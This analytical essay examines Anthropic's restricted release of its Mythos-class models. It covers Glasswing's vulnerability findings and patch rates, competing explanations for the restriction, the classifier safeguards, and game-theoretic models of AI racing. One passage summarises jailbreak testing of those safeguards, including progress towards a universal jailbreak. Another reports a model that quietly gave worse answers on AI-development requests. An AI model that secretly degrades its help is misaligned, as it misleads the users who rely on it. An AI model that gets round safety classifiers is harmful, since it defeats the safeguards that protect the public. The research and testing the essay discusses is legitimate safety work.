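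The head start would be worth less if other models were already as good. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on Schneier on Security, the security writer Bruce Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, but his short post gives no measurements. Anthropic's May report cites the security company XBOW, which found on its own test that Mythos was a "significant step up over all existing models".

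The defender in the game also sees exactly how far the attacker has got with each flaw, and can patch the most urgent one first. Landolt and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic, but argue that the benefit of a pre-release comes from the defender's better tools, not this knowledge. A real defender with thousands of possible flaws has to guess which ones attackers will find, and may spend much of a head start patching flaws that nobody would have exploited.

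Nor does the developer fully control the schedule, as the government's suspension of Fable 5 in June showed.

### What Glasswing's members found and fixed

Mozilla's 271 Firefox fixes fit the theory best. Mozilla says it found the flaws with only an early version of Mythos Preview (quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier on Security, 2026). *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) had earlier reported 22 vulnerabilities found in two weeks with Opus 4.6. Part of the increase from 22 to 271 may come from experience or a longer search.

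Mozilla said "an elite human researcher" could have found every bug it had seen, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. The model's advantage was therefore speed, which a head start is meant to provide. But skilled attackers could have found some of the same flaws without the model.

For most other members, only the number of findings is public. The networking company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of which it considered serious, and several members told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. In its May report, Anthropic did not disclose how many of the members' more than 10,000 serious findings had been fixed. It withheld details to protect users who had not yet installed patches, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking the main claim about the programme's success.

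More is known about open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the first published totals for reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them:

| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
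| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between these dates, maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week, while the number of reports grew by about 149 a week. At that pace, the 4,458 reports without a patch in November would take almost four years to clear. Some are probably false alarms that don't need a patch, since Anthropic sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without outside review. But a patch counts in the table as soon as the maintainer releases it, even if few users have installed it.

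The number of fixes is in dispute. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, checked the totals against Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. He found only 217 marked as fixed, along with 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The ledger shows full details only after a flaw's disclosure window closes, which may explain part of the gap between 217 and 629. Anthropic also corrected some of its totals. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three November figures were lower than October's because the company had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings.

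Outside security firms judged 94 percent of the findings they reviewed to be real, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't plan to fix. Maintainers also rated many findings as less serious than Claude had. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

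The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a similar experience in November. They received 45 reports of vulnerabilities from Anthropic's scanning service and confirmed five, all of low severity, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (daniel.haxx.se). Another 36 described ordinary bugs. Nearly all the reports described a real problem, but fixing those problems took the maintainers' time and made users only slightly safer. Curl is unusually well tested, so other projects may have more serious flaws left to find.

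Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In one case, according to VulnCheck, another security company had found a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. If other defenders can find the same flaws independently, attackers can too, so unreported findings lose value while they wait for review.

The low patching rate suggests that a longer preview would have done little for open-source projects unless they also got more help with repairs. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Companies that repair their own code do so much faster. In three weeks, business customers used Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. In Landolt and colleagues' analysis, too, the defender's speed at writing and testing patches had the largest effect on its losses.

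Money for fixes may therefore protect more people than another week of delay. If a fix costs $20,000, as in the invented example from the discussion of credits, the $111 million margin lost in one week would pay for about 5,500 fixes. That is more than the whole open-source backlog, though money can't quickly produce engineers who know each program well.

Attack data offer only weak evidence on whether the head start worked. *A ledger page with numbers* (Bressers, 2026) summarises VulnCheck's figures for the first half of the year. Recorded vulnerabilities rose sharply, but the number that attackers had exploited was no higher than the year before. Restricted access may have held attackers back, or the danger may have been smaller than many people feared. Fable 5 was on general sale for only a few days of that half-year, so the figures hardly cover the period after the head start.

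### Organisations outside the programme

Most organisations benefit from Glasswing only through patches that somebody else writes. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, expected the number of patches to overwhelm security teams. A hospital with a small IT department might receive several times as many updates as before, with no extra staff to test them.

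Slow installation can leave such an organisation worse off for a time, because a released patch gives attackers clues about the flaw. In Landolt and colleagues' calculations, attackers relied on these clues most when users installed patches slowly, and stopped using them once all users had a patch within a little over two weeks. The game has only one defender, so it can't show how a head start for large software companies affects a hospital that installs their patches months later.

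Organisations that write their own software have no supplier to patch it for them. Those that Anthropic had not invited had to search their code for flaws with weaker models. Anthropic made this easier in May by offering qualifying customers' security teams the tools it had built with Glasswing's members, for use with generally available models.

Open-source maintainers could not always use the model directly either. According to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, was supposed to get access through Glasswing, but after problems with the setup a third party ran the test for him. In October Anthropic opened the scanning service that curl later joined. Maintainers can use it to request a scan without access to the model.

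Governments and regulators outside the programme had to rely on what members told them. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that in May the Dutch government raised concerns about the model's abilities, and that Anthropic had recently allowed members to share their findings with regulators and open-source maintainers. Until then, a Glasswing member could know about a flaw in software that an outside organisation was running and not be free to tell that organisation.

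## Safety, scarce compute or marketing: why Mythos Preview was restricted

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale in April 2026, saying that criminals could use the model for cyberattacks. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company called safety its only motive. Some sceptics suspected that Anthropic could not have served everyone who wanted the model, and others thought the restriction was a marketing campaign. Anthropic's internal discussions are not public, so outsiders can only compare what the company did with what each motive would have led it to do.

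### Danger

According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Platformer reports that one flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and that five million automated tests had missed another in the video software FFmpeg. The model could also combine several flaws in one program into a single attack.

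In the UK AI Security Institute's independent tests, Mythos Preview completed the simulated network intrusion mentioned earlier in three of ten attempts but did not finish a second simulation, called Cooling Tower. The institute concluded that the model could attack poorly defended systems by itself, but expected it to struggle against strong defences.

Outside experts disagreed about how serious the danger was. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, called Glasswing "a big deal, and really necessary". Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* found that security experts took the model's abilities seriously but did not all accept the most alarming claims. Waters's Financial Times column, *Anthropic's Mythos cyber scare signals the economics of AI scarcity*, reported Bruce Schneier's view that the same warning could have come six months earlier or later.

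Schneier's remark raises the question of why Anthropic restricted this model but not Opus 4.6, which it sold to everyone and had already used to find 500 serious flaws. In its June announcement, Anthropic attributed the restriction to the risk of misuse, not to a requirement of its safety framework. A company that restricts a model voluntarily may be unusually cautious, but it can also choose a threshold that suits its business.

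If Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it was dangerous, we would expect early access to have gone to organisations whose software many people depend on, whether or not they could pay. We would also expect Anthropic to release the model once it had working safeguards, or once similar models from rivals made waiting pointless. The general version would block dangerous requests and little else. Any price would be consistent with this explanation.

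### Scarce compute

The best evidence for the scarce-compute explanation is a draft blog post that Anthropic accidentally published about two weeks before the April announcement. In the draft, quoted by The Information, Anthropic described "a large, compute-intensive model" that was "very expensive". It also said it was working to make the model much more efficient before any general release. Anthropic had therefore linked a general release to serving costs before it announced the restriction, although it also warned about cyberattacks in the same draft.

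Anthropic was short of computing capacity at the time. The Information reports that Anthropic's annualised sales more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of the year, and that its service became less reliable as demand outgrew its servers. Users complained in April that Claude had got worse. Stratechery argues that opening Mythos to subscribers, who don't pay by the token, would have made the shortage much worse. Schneier told Waters that Anthropic could not have met the demand for an unrestricted Mythos.

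Scarce compute explains why Anthropic had few Mythos Preview tokens to sell, but not why it turned away customers who would have paid for them. Anthropic could have left the model out of subscriptions and sold it to any API customer at $125 per million output tokens. In the earlier example of a rack of chips, selling Mythos at that price brought in more revenue per hour than selling Opus.

If scarce compute was the main reason for the restriction, we would expect Anthropic to have favoured the highest-paying customers and given away very little. We would also expect it to have widened access and cut the price when new chips arrived or the model became cheaper to run. The general-release version would limit how much people could use it, but not what they could ask.

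### Marketing and market position

*Release tension* (2026), an article in The Economist, calls exclusivity "a powerful marketing tool". JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners, and within days the board of an Asian lender had asked its chief executive how the bank could get access too. Waters adds that software companies without access might lose customers to rivals that could call their products "Mythos-vetted". The publicity also helped Anthropic counter the claim that AI models were becoming interchangeable, just as it prepared to sell shares.

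Sam Altman of OpenAI called this kind of warning "incredible marketing". As quoted in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, he compared it to telling people a bomb is about to fall on them and offering a shelter for $100 million. Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, and OpenAI also restricts access. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* says calling a model too dangerous to release may be a new trend.

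Restricted access can also strengthen a developer's position in the market. It makes distillation harder, which helps protect future prices. *Release tension* adds that restricted access weakens independent products such as Cursor, a programming tool that lets customers switch between developers' models. Cursor can't offer a model it has no access to, so some customers may move to Anthropic's own Claude Code. In security, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools.

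In 2019 OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and Dario Amodei, then its research director, argued that the world needed time to prepare. *Mythical monster* (2026), also from The Economist, notes that developers have since released far more powerful models without catastrophe, which sceptics can cite against such warnings. But OpenAI had no sales to gain from its warning, so the case also suggests that researchers may give such warnings without a commercial motive.

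The marketing explanation faces two main objections. A general release would also have brought Anthropic publicity, along with more revenue. Frightening claims can also lead governments to intervene, as *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* notes in discussing the June suspension of Fable 5. But a warning can be true even if it is good marketing. Ben Thompson of Stratechery compared Anthropic to the boy who cried wolf, but stressed that the wolf does come at the end of the story, and he supported giving defenders early access.

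If marketing was the main reason for the restriction, we would expect Anthropic to have picked famous partners and announced their names, opened the model while public interest was high, and kept the price high for as long as exclusivity supported it. A company protecting its market position would also block requests that help competitors.

### The predictions and the record

A fact helps to decide between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other:

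new odds = old odds × (chance of the fact under A ÷ chance of the fact under B)

The table applies this test informally. "Possible" means that the fact fits the explanation but does not follow from it.

| What happened | Danger | Scarce compute | Marketing and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing admitted makers of critical software and gave them credits | Expected | Credits not expected | Expected for famous partners, not for the unnamed ones |
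| Fable 5 diverts cyber requests and most biology and chemistry requests | Expected | Not expected | Possible, to keep the warning credible |
| Fable 5 diverts suspected distillation | Possible | Not expected | Expected |
| The price fell by 60 percent at general release | No prediction | Expected if costs had fallen | Not expected |
| Anthropic limited Fable 5 on subscriptions because of capacity | No prediction | Expected | Possible |
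| Mythos 5 stayed restricted after Fable 5 went on sale | Expected | Not expected | Possible |
| OpenAI also restricted a model with strong cyber abilities | Expected | Not expected | Expected |

The most informative comparison is between Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are the same model at the same price. Anthropic needs about as many chips to serve either, so a chip shortage can't explain why any customer could buy Fable 5 in June while most still couldn't get Mythos 5. An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that the difference lay in "what our safeguards will allow".

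OpenAI's restriction in April also suggests that the reason was safety rather than scarce compute. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI offered a version of GPT-5.4 with stronger hacking abilities to vetted users only. It had launched the ordinary GPT-5.4 a month earlier, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the restriction. OpenAI also told investors that it had added computing power faster than Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Stratechery. But OpenAI may have followed Anthropic's example for publicity as well as for safety.

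Suppose danger and scarcity start out equally likely to be the main reason Mythos Preview was restricted. If Mythos 5 had a 90 percent chance of staying restricted under danger and a 10 percent chance under scarcity, its continued restriction moves the odds to 9 to 1 for danger. If the price cut was twice as likely under scarcity as under danger, the odds fall to 4.5 to 1. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the price cut can support scarcity without outweighing the rest of the evidence.

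The timing of the general release is harder to interpret because safeguards and computing capacity improved together. Parekh's *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth* reports that Anthropic agreed in May to use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. On 28 May, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026), Anthropic announced "swift progress" on safeguards and said it would release Mythos-level models to all customers within weeks. Computing capacity was still short in June, when Anthropic sold Fable 5 to API customers without a limit but rationed it for subscribers. It could have done the same in April, which suggests that the shortage was not its only reason for waiting.

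Danger is a weaker explanation for one of Fable 5's original limits. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the model's 319-page system card, a document about its abilities and risks, that Fable 5 would quietly give worse answers to requests for help with advanced AI development. Business Insider's *Researchers Are Furious Over Anthropic’s Hidden AI Limits* (2026) quotes an AI training expert at the startup Prime Intellect who objected to the limit and its secrecy. Competitors are among those most likely to ask for such help, so the limit protected Anthropic's position. It may also have had a safety purpose, since safety frameworks treat faster AI development as a risk too. *Behold Mythos!* lists AI development among the topics where users are notified when a weaker model answers, so Anthropic seems to have made the limit visible later.

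### When a restriction is also profitable

A company can have several motives at once, although the calculation of odds treats them as alternatives. In April Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, expected developers to keep their best models from the public because of limited computing power, economics, competitive advantage and safety together, according to iPress.ua's *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, a Ukrainian report based on Bloomberg.

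A restriction can also make a product more desirable even if the company never wanted the restriction, so a marketing benefit doesn't prove a marketing motive. OpenAI limited the preview of GPT-5.6 in June because the government asked it to, yet *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* still raised the concern that the restriction was "great marketing" for the developers.

The earlier rule for waiting shows why a profitable restriction reveals so little. A self-interested developer waits as long as its share of the avoided harm exceeds *m*, the margin that it loses in a week. Scarcity and exclusivity both reduce *m*:

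*m* = margin on the new model − margin the same chips earn elsewhere − value of exclusivity

Suppose that general sale would earn $110 million a week but use chips that now earn $90 million a week from other models, and that exclusivity is worth $30 million a week. Then *m* is −$10 million, and the developer restricts the model even if it expects no harm. Once it has enough spare chips to serve all its models, *m* rises to $80 million. Keeping the model restricted now means giving up money, and only then can outsiders learn how much the developer would give up for safety. Waters likewise writes that outsiders could not tell how much of the Mythos decision was caution and how much was self-interest.

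*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports an October post on X in which Amodei said that Anthropic had had Mythos-class models since February but waited until June for stronger cyber safeguards. As a result, he wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, the restriction is evidence that Anthropic would give up money for safety.

There are reasons to discount this claim. Amodei made it in reply to a critic, five days before the date on Anthropic's share prospectus. Developers also normally need some time to test a finished model, so not all of the four months can count as a sacrifice. While chips were scarce, Anthropic could have earned little from its lead without selling less of its other models. Even so, it may have lost customers who would have chosen Claude and stayed.

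Fable 5's biology safeguards are better evidence of a safety motive than the April restriction. Amodei said that biologists joke about how strict the safeguards are and that rivals sometimes use that strictness to sell their own models. Diverting a biology question to Opus 4.8 brings Anthropic no obvious publicity and gives the customer a reason to leave. It saves only some computing, because Opus still has to answer.

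### From a warning to a public product

Two months after warning about Mythos Preview, Anthropic was selling Fable, a model of the same class, to the public. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson asks why the company released Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous. He says the question seems to support the cynics, though he finds the company's actions understandable. Reuters noted that a wider release could extend the momentum behind Anthropic's $965 billion valuation as the company and OpenAI raced to go public.

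Anthropic replies that the release was always the plan. In April it said it hoped to offer Mythos-level abilities to all users once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. On this account, the release was not a reversal, because the dangerous abilities stayed restricted, but that holds only if the safeguards work.

Fable 5's safeguards consist mainly of classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. If they detect a dangerous request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. The cyber classifiers cover writing exploits and other stages of an attack, such as scouting a target and moving through its network. In Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for Glasswing's members. It planned a separate programme to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards, but not the cyber ones,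 for selected biologists.

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It widened the block partly because of a test in which models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a type of virus used to deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic said it accepted overly broad safeguards so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. Its head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

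Anthropic published several results on how well the cyber safeguards resist misuse. A jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of requests.

| Test of Fable 5 | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cyberattack tasks | No progress on any task | Nobody tried to evade the safeguards |
| Harmful single requests from an outside partner, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques | Fable 5 complied with none | Real attackers can spread a task over many requests |
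| Public bug bounty, over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak | Success depends on who takes part |
| UK AI Security Institute | Progress towards a universal jailbreak | The institute had only a brief testing period |

These results support the claim that Fable 5 was much harder to misuse than an unprotected Mythos model, but they do not show that it was safe against a skilled and patient attacker. The institute's result is the most worrying, because a government tester made progress in a short time. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough to detect before attackers can use them on a large scale.

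The government's suspension of both models three days after launch is harder to weigh. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the causes included a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as well as fears about cybersecurity and unauthorised Chinese access. As an investor in Anthropic and a reseller of its models, Amazon had little commercial reason to exaggerate the danger. But the government was in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, and the order alone doesn't show that the safeguards had failed.

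In September, Anthropic reportedly left the UK AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing for Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so for one of its models (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). For that release, customers therefore had to rely more on Anthropic's own tests and on testers it had chosen.

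## How competition changes the timing

A rival that releases first can take customers from a waiting developer and cut short the defenders' head start. Each developer therefore has to guess what the other will do before deciding whether to release now or wait.

### Two developers, one decision

Suppose developers A and B have each finished an equally capable model. Each can release it now or wait four weeks while defenders fix flaws. The numbers are invented:

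- If either developer releases now, the expected harm is $1 billion. A second early release adds nothing, because attackers can already use the first model.
- Each developer bears 15 percent of that harm, or $150 million, whichever of them released early. For example, new regulation may hit both.
- A developer that releases while the other waits takes $200 million of margin from it.

The table compares each outcome with both waiting. Each cell gives A's result first and then B's, in millions of dollars.

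| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −350, +50 |
| A releases now | +50, −350 | −150, −150 |

If B waits, A gains $50 million by releasing. If B releases, A loses $150 million by releasing but would lose $350 million by waiting. A therefore does better by releasing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both release, and each ends up $150 million worse off than if both had waited, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

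Now suppose each developer bears 25 percent of the harm, or $250 million:

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −450, −50 |
| A releases now | −50, −450 | −250, −250 |

A developer that expects the other to wait now prefers to wait as well. Waiting has become stable, but so has releasing, because neither developer wants to be the only one left waiting. This is a coordination game, in which the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. In this example, joint waiting is stable if

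harm borne by each developer > margin taken from a waiting rival

A more dangerous model or a penalty for releasing early has the same effect as a larger share of the harm. With the original 15 percent share, a penalty above $50 million makes joint waiting stable, and one above $200 million makes waiting better even after the rival has released.

Some executives have described their situation as a coordination game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January whether he would support a pause in development if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

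In the right-hand column of both tables, the harm appears in both of A's results, so it can't affect A's choice. This is the central idea in Tan's (2025) *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which models when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do all human mental work. Each player expects the other to go ahead, so even a much larger catastrophe wouldn't deter either of them. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players decide before the race begins and restraint becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan also assumes that the second player gets almost nothing, which doesn't fit the present market well, because customers move between developers within months.

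*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that such races are prisoner's dilemmas, partly because racing makes rivals more likely to race. In the first table, A gains $50 million only if B keeps waiting. If A's release leads B to release at once, A loses $150 million.

### Safety as the price of speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of racing and safety, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI works safely instead of causing a disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. "Enmity", also between 0 and 1, measures how much a team minds another team's success. At 1, a team minds another team's success as much as a disaster.

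If all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses

precautions = lead over the second team ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives precautions of 0.4 and a 60 percent chance of disaster. A lead of 0.5 allows full precautions.

More teams usually increase the danger. If there is full enmity between teams, capabilities are distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a similar effect when more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, because the firms shift resources from safety to speed.

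### When firms can respond to each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which might represent progress in controlling AI, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm's technology is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means that the firms advance together at speed *g*.

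A firm's own development raises its profit at a rate *α*, and its rival's development lowers that profit at a smaller rate *β*. The result depends on the annual risk of disaster from racing. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither firm gains by changing only its own strategy. The last column uses invented values of 60 percent a year for *α*, 40 percent for *β* and 0.5 for *g*.

| Equilibrium | Condition on the risk | Example |
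|---|---|---|
| Racing only | Below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*) | Below 10% a year |
| Racing and pacing both possible | Between the two limits | 10% to 30% |
| Pacing only | Above (1 − *g*) × *α* | Above 30% |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. If the risk is below this limit, the two firms would rather accept it even if they decided jointly, and permanent pacing is impossible. If the firms also discount future profits heavily enough, permanent racing is the only possible outcome from a level start.

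The upper limit is the growth that a firm gives up by keeping to the safe pace while its rival races. Above this limit, a firm does better by slowing down even if its rival never does, so both firms racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. But this doesn't guarantee safety. If the technology is already far above the threshold, the leader keeps racing because safety would take too long to catch up.

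Between the limits, the firms face the same problem as A and B in the second table. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing. The leader ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced throughout.

The threat of a permanent race can keep both firms pacing. Both pace as long as neither breaks away, but if either does, both race forever. The threat is credible because a firm's best response to a racing rival is to race. It works whenever pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as a permanent race.

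The threat works only if firms notice a breach soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between developing a model internally and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that starts racing in secret builds a lead before its rival can respond. In the example above, with future profits discounted at 30 percent a year and a constant risk of 12 percent a year, firms keep pacing only if the delay is at most about six months. At a risk of 20 percent, they keep pacing with a delay of up to 2.9 years, because they would lose more from a race.

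In a staged release, a developer that holds back a finished model for safety reasons may also conceal its progress for longer, so rivals have less reason to believe that it is holding back at all. By Amodei's account, Anthropic had Mythos-class models about four months before it opened them to the public. A developer can avoid this doubt by announcing the model's abilities early, as Anthropic did in April, or by giving outside evaluators access to internal models.

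Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that public knowledge of capabilities can make disaster more likely. With two teams and the values used above, it raises the chance from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions. The teams in their model can't respond to a breach, so they can use the information only to judge how hard they have to compete. When firms can respond over time, they can also use it to punish a breach.

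Trust matters as well as information. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm can't restart development once it has stopped. In their model, both firms race until disaster strikes if each has too little confidence that its rival is rational enough to stop. Faster detection can make matters worse for a time, because a firm may wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping too.

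### How strong is the pressure to race?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) divides the pressure into three parts. In the paper, three companies develop AI from the point where it automates the programming work of AI research to the point where it surpasses top human experts. This takes 18 months when they race and 69 months under a common rule that limits research to the level best for the three companies together.

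Gan measures the pressure by asking how much one more month of delay must reduce the total risk before a company accepts it. This hurdle is

hurdle = *N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* the monthly discount rate, *π* the share of the companies' combined value that goes to the winner as a prize, and *κ* the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning it. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25 percent, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month. The last column assumes a lower chance of catastrophe. Its contest figure is what remains after subtracting the other two parts from the total.

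| Part of the hurdle, percent a month | 75% chance of catastrophe when racing | 25% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting: later profits are worth less | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Harm that falls on the other companies | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | 7.5 | About 1.0 |
| Total | 8.3 | 1.7 |

Gan inferred the contest's effect from assumptions, not from measurements of a real market. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing companies put half of their computing power into research, and set *κ* so that this was their best choice. The part attributed to the contest is therefore whatever discounting and harm to others do not explain. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8 percent, no value of *κ* fits the assumed speed.

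The contest's share of the extra danger also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest while companies still count only a third of the harm closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after they count all of the harm closes only 39 percent. This is because a company that counts a third of the harm gives three times as much relative weight to every gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent.

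Slowing down reduces the risk much less when one company does it alone than when all three do. If one company cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If all three do, it falls to 6 percent.

### From development speed to release dates

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* and Gan's model both deal with the speed of development, not with when a developer releases a finished AI model to customers. Gan also leaves sales during the race out of the companies' payoffs. The percentages therefore don't apply to a choice between releasing in June or July.

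As with research, a developer has more reason to delay a release if it expects its rivals to delay too. Competition for customers also rewards early releases, just as it rewards fast research. Holding back may be easier to sustain for releases than for research, because everyone notices a public launch within hours and a rival with a finished model can respond almost at once. However, developers can't see whether a rival has a finished model.

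A delayed release also costs less than a pause in development, since the developer can keep training its next model during the delay. But the disasters in these models end every firm's profits, while a wave of cyberattacks would leave the developers in business and mostly harm other people. Gan counts only harm to the other companies, so the pressure that comes from harm to others could be much larger for a release decision. The first two-developer table may therefore describe a release decision better than the second.

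### Leaders and close rivals

A developer with a clear lead can do more good by delaying a release than one with a close rival, because the rival's launch would soon end the benefit of the delay. Some safety frameworks also let a developer relax its rules when a rival releases a model without similar protections.

The effect on revenue is less clear. Suppose a new model adds $130 million a week while it is the best on the market and $50 million once a rival has matched it. Before the rival's launch, each week of waiting costs the leader $130 million. After the launch, each week costs $50 million plus the revenue lost when customers leave for the rival's better model. The launch therefore makes waiting more expensive only if those departures cost more than $80 million a week. A leader can wait without falling behind, but it gives up its most profitable weeks. It also has more sales to lose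 if a release goes wrong.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a position. Pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead, and players tended to follow an opponent's unsafe choice with one of their own.

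This is weak evidence about leads. The experiment tested whether a higher maximum risk made players more careful, and it found no difference between maximums of 60 and 90 percent. The result about position came from a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants. It was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of that analysis, and only for rounds after both players had chosen safely. Individuals playing a short game also don't face the boards, investors and regulators that a company does.

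### What the launches of 2026 show

Anthropic and OpenAI often launched models close together:

| Anthropic | OpenAI | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April: Mythos Preview, for invited organisations | Mid-April: a version of GPT-5.4 for vetted users | About a week |
| 9 June: Fable 5 | 26 June: GPT-5.6, limited preview | 17 days |
| 1 September: Fable 5.1 | 3 September: GPT-6 Astra | 2 days |
| 22 September: Opus 5.5 | 22 September: GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Hours |
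| 9 November: Fable 5.2 | 17 November: GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 days |

Forlini calls Fable 5.2 Anthropic's answer to GPT-6 Astra and notes that OpenAI had launched a security model, GPT-6 Cyber, late the week before. Nobody can train a frontier model in a few days, so gaps this short must result from decisions about when to launch models that were already finished or nearly finished. A developer might bring a launch forward to get ahead of a rival, or hold a model back until the rival has shown its own.

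Coincidence could also explain much of the pattern. OpenAI had six launches in the 32 weeks from 7 April to 17 November, counting GPT-6 Cyber. If it had chosen those dates at random, the chance of at least one falling within eight days of a given Anthropic launch in the middle of the period would still be 38 percent. The table also leaves out some launches, such as Opus 5 in July, which makes the pattern look stronger.

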